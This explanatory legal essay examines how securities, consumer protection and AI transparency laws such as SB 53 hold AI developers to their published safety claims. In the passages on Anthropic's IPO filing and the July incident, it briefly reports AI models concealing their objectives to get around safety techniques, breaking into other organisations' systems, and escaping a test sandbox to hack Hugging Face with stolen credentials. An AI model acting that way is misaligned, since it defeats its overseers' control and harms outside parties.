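Investors who never use a developer's model can still lose money if a safety claim hides a problem that later drives down the share price. Under US securities law, they can sue over such a claim, and so can the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets.

### What an investor has to prove

Rule 10b-5 is the main federal rule against securities fraud. Part (b) bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the company's other statements misleading. In a March 2025 opinion about driverless cars, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw), Judge Shalina Kumar set out what investors must establish.

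The statement must be false or misleading as a reasonable investor would understand it. It must also be material, which means the truth would probably have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. A 3% failure rate on self-harm requests might be immaterial for a company that sells mainly coding tools, but material for one that sells to schools.

Investors must then show scienter, which means an intent to deceive or a recklessness about the truth that goes beyond carelessness. The complaint must contain specific facts that make fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors normally have to meet this standard before they can demand internal documents, so a suit over an unpublished safety test often depends on evidence from a leak, a whistleblower or a regulator.

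The statement must be connected to the buying or selling of shares, but it does not have to mention them. Kumar cited an earlier case in which technical information in medical journals could qualify if analysts used the journals. A system card could also qualify if analysts use it to value the developer.

Finally, investors must prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects public information. An investor can therefore sue without having opened the system card, though a customer would struggle to bring a warranty claim on that basis. The investor must still show that the truth coming out caused the loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price.

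### Opinions, silence and hypothetical risks

The Supreme Court considered the phrase "we believe" in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the company's opinion had misled them.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors, who expect a company to have a reasonable basis for its stated beliefs. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees. If sincerity were always enough, a company could avoid liability for almost any conclusion by putting "we believe" in front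 of it.

Under *Omnicare*, a company need not disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. Investors have to identify particular facts that the company left out about the basis for its opinion. The company can protect itself by explaining that basis or making clear how tentative its belief is. *Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since applied the decision's reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

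Another appeals court took a fairly forgiving view in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi had told investors it was optimistic that the FDA would approve a multiple sclerosis drug, but did not disclose that FDA staff had repeatedly criticised its trial design. The court held that Sanofi's optimistic statements were not misleading, partly because sophisticated investors know that drug companies and regulators argue about evidence. An AI developer could make a similar argument about disagreements with outside evaluators, though AI evaluation is much newer and investors know less about what is normal.

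In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court considered a company's silence about a risk. Macquarie owned storage tanks for a type of fuel oil that a new shipping rule was about to restrict, but it did not discuss the rule with investors. Its shares fell by about 41% after it revealed that demand for the tanks had dropped. The investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the risk.

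The Court unanimously held that silence alone does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak. Rule 10b-5(b) covers omissions only if they make some other statement misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

Suppose Model M's developer has an unpublished test in which 40% of long conversations about self-harm went wrong. If the developer has said nothing about self-harm, investors have no claim under this part of the rule. If it has published specimen (a), with its count of 970 refusals, they can argue that leaving out the test made the sentence misleading. *Macquarie* therefore gives companies a reason to say less, unless another law requires them to speak. The EU is stricter about silence, because companies with shares on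 its regulated markets must generally disclose price-sensitive inside information as soon as possible, although they can sometimes delay.

A company can also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, as the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Alphabet* (2021). In 2018, Google found that a software flaw had exposed private data from its Google+ social network for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy problems might harm the business, but they did not disclose the flaw. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

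The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, but investors alleged that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The court let the claim proceed even though the misuse had not visibly hurt the business when Facebook gave the warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it. Some other appeals courts are more lenient, reasoning that readers expect risk factors to concern the future. The Ninth Circuit's approach is likely to matter most for the developers based in San Francisco.

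### Predictions and initial public offerings

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for predictions. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement, such as a plan or forecast, if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

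Courts may protect a prediction, such as "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models," but a report about the past, such as "Model M refused 970 of 1,000 requests," gets no protection. If a sentence contains both, courts may protect only the prediction.

The law excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public and investors have no earlier filings against which to judge its forecasts. The law also protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so a developer that raises money privately does not qualify. Developers can still rely on an older doctrine under which courts consider whether specific warnings made a prediction harmless, but the law's protection is stronger.

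Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives IPO investors another claim, which is usually easier to prove than fraud.

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any made in connection with trading in securities, including on a website | Those in the registration statement |
| State of mind | Intent or recklessness | None required to hold the company liable |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
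| Loss | Investors must prove that the deception caused it | The company can reduce damages by proving that something else caused it |
| Silence | Not enough alone | Enough if the rules required disclosure |

A system card is not normally part of the registration statement, so investors would usually have to sue over it under Rule 10b-5. If a developer copies a safety rating from the card into the registration statement, the developer could be liable even for an honest mistake.

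### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

*Shamoon v. GM*, a case about driverless cars, is a close precedent because executives described the same technology in both loose and technical terms. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which operated robotaxis in San Francisco. After one of the robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023, investors sued, alleging that the companies had exaggerated how well the cars drove and then misled the public about the accident.

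The investors argued that "fully driverless" meant a car needed no human help, and alleged that remote staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar dismissed most of these claims because GM and Cruise had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the car. Cruise's safety report and news stories had also disclosed the remote operators.

The engineering body SAE International had published a technical definition of "Level 4." A Level 4 system must do all the driving within its operating conditions and bring the car to a safe stop if it cannot continue. The investors alleged that remote staff took over parts of the driving 2% to 4% of the time and that cars regularly stalled in traffic. If so, the cars did not meet the definition. Kumar found that the investors had adequately alleged that the claim was false.

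The investors also challenged statements that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. That challenge failed because they made many allegations about erratic robotaxis but gave no comparable figures for human drivers. AI developers often compare a new model with its predecessor, and a suit over such a comparison would need results for both models. If the developer publishes those results, critics can check the comparison.

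The Level 4 claims could proceed against Cruise and two of its executives, chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Wayne West. According to the complaint, both received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, and senior staff briefed them on the most serious safety assessments. The claim against Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, failed even though she had also described the cars as Level 4. She attended Cruise's board meetings and received quarterly updates, but the investors had no facts showing that she knew the cars fell short of Level 4.

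After the accident, Cruise gave reporters a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and said the car had stopped immediately after the impact. It did stop, but then it drove on. Kumar allowed the claim over these half-truths to proceed against Cruise and Vogt. She relied partly on the fact that Cruise had told some regulators the truth but withheld the full video from others, which made it harder to believe that the company had only wanted to investigate before speaking.

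In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. Bloomberg Tax's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) confirms the dismissal and explains that people at Cruise, not GM, had made the statements still at issue. A similar argument could help an AI developer's parent company if the developer alone published a misleading system card.

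The case against the Cruise defendants continued. In late May, the investors asked Kumar to let them sue on behalf of all affected shareholders, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Kumar's 2025 ruling did not decide whether Cruise's cars met the Level 4 definition.

### The security statement on SolarWinds' website

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020, it revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into many of its customers' systems. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

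Part of the case concerned SolarWinds' "Security Statement", which Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* describes as a technical document for customers on the company's website. Many developers now publish similar statements in a trust center. In its statement, SolarWinds described its password rules and limits on staff access, among other practices. The SEC alleged that the company often failed to follow them and that one of its passwords was "solarwinds123".

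In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. The SEC could continue only with its fraud claims over the Security Statement, a page written for customers. It had plausibly alleged that the page's descriptions of access controls and passwords were false and material. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he treated the company's other public statements from before the attack as puffery. He also rejected the claims about its risk disclosures to investors.

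*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the SEC later conceded in a joint statement that SolarWinds had used practices described in the Security Statement, including access based on staff roles and rules for complex passwords. This made it harder to prove the Security Statement false, because the SEC would have had to show that lapses were serious enough to make the descriptions misleading.

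The two sides reached a preliminary settlement in July 2025, but it fell through. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency was exercising its discretion and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The 2024 ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers can still cite its reasoning against a company that publishes detailed security claims for customers.

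Investors may therefore be able to use a developer's trust center page against it. A statement such as "we apply our biological weapons filters to all traffic" would be false if the company had exempted one group of users. "We apply the filters to customer traffic on our commercial API" might be true, as long as the company did not use it to suggest that the filters ran everywhere.

### Scope mismatch

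*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), by three lawyers at the US law firm Cooley, describes a related danger. New state laws require developers to publish or file detailed records about their AI systems. Those records usually cover particular models, risks and uses, while executives tend to speak more broadly to investors. Pao and colleagues call the difference a "scope mismatch".

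In one example, a company's transparency report describes an incident reporting system that covers only one family of models. The chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting for every AI system its customers build on those models. Investors can argue that the chief executive's statement is false and cite the narrower scope in the transparency report as evidence.

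Pao and colleagues advise companies to check their statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". They also recommend using each technical term consistently and recording the basis for a claim before making it. This advice is sensible for developers that describe a model in a system card, a launch post and an earnings call within a few weeks. GM and Cruise had explained the phrase "fully driverless" consistently, which protected them when investors challenged it.

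The lawyers write that Cruise argued "fully driverless" and "Level 4" were interchangeable, but the investors made that argument. They also attribute the accident ruling mainly to the contrast with regulatory records, but Kumar relied at least as much on a law firm's internal investigation, which found that Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement. Regulatory records can strengthen a case, but investors still need evidence about the people who made or approved the misleading statement.

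Compliance records could supply some of that evidence. A new Connecticut law, for example, requires large developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. A chief executive who received such a summary would find it harder to use the defense that worked for Barra.

Investors have not yet brought many of these cases. Pao and colleagues cite a count by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025. The reported increases of 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023 imply 15 and 7 cases in those years. The count covers all AI-related suits, not just those about safety, and the numbers are too small to show much of a trend.

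### Does the law reward vague claims?

Courts can test a precise claim against a definition or a record, but Pao and colleagues note that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery. In *SolarWinds*, claims based on detailed descriptions of security practices survived, while those based on general descriptions did not. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public because it is hard to measure against a technical standard. Their advice may reach developers directly, since their firm, Cooley, is one of those working on OpenAI's planned listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*.

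A developer that followed this advice too closely would tell the public less. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove and doesn't help investors value the company. "Model M refused 97% of self-harm requests" is useful, but someone might prove it wrong.

But the incentive is weaker than it first appears, because precision alone did not cause the trouble in either case. "Level 4" was a precise claim about how the cars drove in service. Specimen (a) is at least as precise, but it covers only one set of tests at one group of settings. If the developer counted honestly and did not withhold contrary results, investors would have little to attack. The most dangerous claim is a precise one that goes beyond the evidence, and a scope condition can limit it to what the evidence supports.

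Kumar found that "fully driverless" had a fairly clear meaning and that the cars matched it. She did not dismiss the phrase as puffery, so the example doesn't show that vagueness protects a company either.

General safety assurances can also lead to liability. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about its commitment to safety and its accident rate. A federal court in West Virginia let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. Safety was central to the value of a mining company, and Massey had used those claims to reassure investors after earlier accidents. A court could take the same view of an AI developer that presents safety as a reason to buy its products or shares.

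A technical term gives investors less protection when the company making the claim controls what the term means. Cruise could not redefine Level 4 because SAE International wrote the definition, but AI developers write many of their own safety thresholds. When Anthropic says that a model does not cross its "CB-2" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, investors can compare the claim with Anthropic's definition. However, Anthropic can revise that definition for later models.

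### Which developers have sold shares?

Several frontier developers now have public shareholders. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in an IPO in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic began trading on November 19 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

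OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement but had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). OpenAI's private investors already have some protection, because Rule 10b-5 applies to private sales of shares. They would normally have to prove that they personally relied on a statement, since there is no public market price from which a court could presume reliance.

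Anthropic's safety warnings to investors are unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page registration statement, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of Anthropic's risk factors as 69,800 words, more than four times that of Meta's when it went public.

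Some of these warnings describe possible events. Anthropic wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Other warnings concern the present. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company disclosed its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result".

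The second kind of disclosure is more useful to investors and safer under *Alphabet*. A company that wrote only that its models "could" evade its safety techniques, when it had already seen them do so, would be presenting a known problem as a possibility. The warning about harmful independent actions raises the same issue, because Claude models had already broken into other organisations' systems during tests. But Anthropic had disclosed those incidents by September, before it filed the registration statement in October, so investors would struggle to show that it had hidden them, whatever tense it used in a particular risk factor.

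Critics dispute that the filing's length makes it candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot" while trying to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

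Chakravorti's complaint is partly about the law. Risk factors are supposed to explain what makes the shares a risky investment, so a company discusses harm to the public mainly in terms of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Anthropic's warnings often follow this pattern. Ortutay quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. A danger that never affected the share price might not be material to investors, even if it seriously harmed people.

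Long warnings also help the company defend itself. If a model later causes serious harm, Anthropic can argue that it told investors this could happen. The argument is stronger if the warning was specific, and it fails if the company already knew the harm had occurred and did not tell them.

### "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low"

Suppose Model M's developer goes public in October 2026 and includes specimen (c) in its registration statement. In January, a newspaper reveals the unpublished test in which 40% of long conversations about self-harm went wrong. Shares that investors bought for $50 fall to $40.

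Under *Omnicare*, investors could argue that the developer did not believe its own statement, or that it left out facts that conflicted with the basis investors would expect the statement to have. Neither argument requires them to show that the risk was actually high. The first would probably fail without an email or a witness showing that executives privately thought the risk was high.

The second is much stronger. A reasonable investor would expect the developer to have tested the product as people use it and to have taken the results into account. Long conversations are an ordinary use of a chatbot, and a 40% failure rate on a test about self-harm is far more serious than one junior employee's doubts. The developer could answer that the test used deliberately difficult prompts, that a safeguard in the finished product caught most of the failures, or that such conversations are rare. Any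 of these might explain why it honestly believed the risk was low. But it would have been in a better position if it had published the test and the explanation together.

The claim would also be strong if the developer had run no relevant tests beyond the 300 conversations in specimen (b), which could miss a failure rate of up to about 1%. The developer could still sincerely call that risk low, but investors would probably assume that it had done more testing. It could avoid misleading them by stating the size and limits of the test alongside its belief.

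Because (c) appeared in the registration statement, buyers could sue under section 11 without proving intent. The 1995 law's protection excludes IPOs, so the developer couldn't use it even if a court treated the sentence as a prediction. Someone who bought 1,000 shares in the offering and still held them could claim up to $10,000, less any loss the developer could show had another cause. If the company had sold 20 million shares, the claims could reach $200 million. Under a contract like Anthropic's, the customer that built a study assistant on Model M could recover at most $60,000 for a careless misstatement.

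If the developer had published (c) only in its system card, the investors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5. They would need facts showing that someone responsible for the sentence knew about the 40% result or recklessly ignored it. As in the Cruise case, it would help to show that the result appeared in a report executives regularly received. Evidence that a safety researcher knew about the test would be weaker if that researcher had no part in the system card.

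The developer would also argue that (c) is too vague to matter. That might work for a company that sells mainly coding tools, but it is less convincing for one that depends on schools and tells investors that its reputation for safety wins customers. The 20% fall in the share price would help the investors show that the market cared, although the developer could blame part of it on other news. The student who received the self-harm instructions could recover nothing under these rules unless she had also bought shares.

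## What do AI transparency laws make developers stand by?

Contract, consumer protection and securities law mostly deal with what a company has chosen to say, so a developer that never published a safety framework could not be held to one. California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to put safety information in writing, and California also requires them to follow the safety policies they publish.

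### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

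A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer describes its approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models inside the company. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

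The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

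A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can meet these legal requirements with a system card, which companies used to publish voluntarily.

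A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Each ban exempts a statement made in good faith, but only if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless statement can still break the law. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 have to prove intent or recklessness, which is harder than proving carelessness.

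The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but owe no penalty under that clause.

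SB 53 does little directly for an injured person. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the act creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. But it leaves existing rights and remedies in place. A court would have to decide whether someone who lost money or property could enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law.

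SB 53 largely does not cover the three specimen claims about Model M, even if its developer is large enough to qualify, because self-harm instructions given to one user at a time are not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A false count in (a), the claim of 970 refusals in 1,000 requests, could therefore violate consumer protection law but not SB 53. The result would be different if the developer wrote, "We believe the risk that Model M will help someone build a biological weapon is low." The Attorney General could then ask whether the developer held that belief and whether its tests made the belief reasonable, which the words "we believe" would not show.

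### A duty that the developer writes

Before SB 53, a company that didn't follow its own safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a deception claim. Now failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, even if it misleads nobody and causes no harm. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to comply because it sincerely misunderstands its own framework is still in violation.

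But the developer also writes the commitments it has to comply with. "We will halt development if a model reaches this threshold" creates a duty the state can enforce, while "We may consider additional measures, as appropriate" creates almost no duty. A scope condition can therefore determine what the developer has to do under SB 53, whereas under consumer protection law it affects what readers understand.

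### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. This was the first public dispute over the duty, and the two sides disagreed about a table.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each dangerous capability in a row, with columns for the threshold, the risk and the required safeguards. For "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition. The risk column includes the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in a passage about models that could get around the company's monitoring and containment. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, without human direction.

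OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Near the end of the card, OpenAI added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could be read as applying the safeguards to any internal deployment rated High in cybersecurity, "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model". OpenAI said it had meant them to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

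The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

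The critics have the better reading of the table. The column that sets out what OpenAI must do is unqualified, and the phrase OpenAI relies on is in a column explaining why the capability is dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, read the framework as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment once a model reached High cyber capability. This suggests that the critics' reading was the natural one, though it was not certain even then.

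OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and also has High capability in any of the main categories. This suggests the drafters were worried about the combination. OpenAI already rated other models High in biology, and the biology row requires no misalignment safeguards.

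However, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has adequate protection against a misaligned model. On this reading, OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, not cite it as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring checked the model's activity only afterwards.

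The evidence about autonomy was also mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 tries, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges in a separate test by Irregular, a security lab. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

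*ChatGPT 5.3 Codex is also good at coding*, another LessWrong post, argues that a developer that can't rule out a High capability should treat the model as having it. OpenAI did that for cybersecurity but did the opposite for autonomy. It could reply that it classified the cyber capability as High out of caution and that nothing obliged it to do the same for autonomy. That might be a good legal answer, but it would reassure few people who had read the framework as a promise.

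The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Can a system card narrow the framework?

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, even to weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law has no rule on how developers may clarify their frameworks.

If OpenAI's note changed the commitment, the company needed to publish a revised framework and its reasons. The change should not excuse a release that the old version did not allow. If the note changed nothing, the old wording still applies. OpenAI's account of what it had meant would carry limited weight, because the public could not have known about an intention that the framework didn't state. The note could still help OpenAI against a claim that it had misled people about its compliance, because OpenAI used it to disclose how it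 was reading the rule.

There is a case for some leniency. Every long policy contains unclear passages, and a developer that finds one should tell the public, as OpenAI did. If the state punished every such note, developers would learn to leave them out. A fair rule would apply a clarification to later releases but hold the current one to what a reasonable reader would have understood the framework to mean beforehand. OpenAI would probably fail that test because of the framework's wording, but the penalty could be lower because it disclosed the problem itself.

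### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) described it as an account of how the company's practices align with new legal requirements and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is OpenAI's framework under California law and is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". The two frameworks differ on some of the most important commitments.

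| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably hardened targets | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Safety measures "as appropriate" |
| A model that can carry out entirely new attacks on hardened targets by itself | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
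| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it decides a release needs deeper testing and this is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts |

If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state can no longer use the compliance duty to enforce the safeguard in dispute or the pledge to halt development. The Attorney General could argue that both documents count, because OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. Either way, the ban on misleading statements covers what OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework about managing catastrophic risk.

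There is no evidence that the February dispute prompted the new document. OpenAI also needed a public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, and the document serves as one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary commitments.

The distinction mattered by July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Several experts argued that the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which the Preparedness Framework requires a halt to development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about this. The article called the framework voluntary, but in February Nolan had described the company's commitments as legally binding. Both could be right, because OpenAI had since named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

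Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said that the models in the July incident clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. He also noted that the Critical threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which could lead to another argument about wording. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

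### Why the July hack reportedly fell outside SB 53

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the term covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, and the article adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

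The statute defines four types of incident, and the last does not require an injury. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and says it did not tell the models to leave, so the exception may not apply to the escape.

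OpenAI has a better argument based on the word "deceptive". Its models got out by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deception of OpenAI. They later used stolen credentials, but against Hugging Face. The state would also have to show an increased risk of catastrophe, as the act defines it. California's suit over the incident relies on other laws.

Even if SB 53 had covered the hack, the public might not have heard about it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

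In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the act to models still in training or testing. The change would require developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that, with the legislative session nearly over, the changes might not pass in time. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive would not make the request a bad idea, since the July hack had exposed a real gap.

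On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He later signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In November, the state released its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

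### New York and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new specialised office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and read their frameworks.

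The bill that New York's legislature first passed was much tougher. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own policies. In September 2025, Winshell compared that bill with SB 53 in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* and concluded that California had traded away safety and liability provisions. New York later dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases as well.

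Congress could override both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In late August 2026, Congress was still deadlocked, according to The Next Web. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own.

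### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act relies less on public statements. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested them. They must give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The Dublin company that sells a study assistant based on Model M would have a right to this information even if it never found the system card.

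The act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

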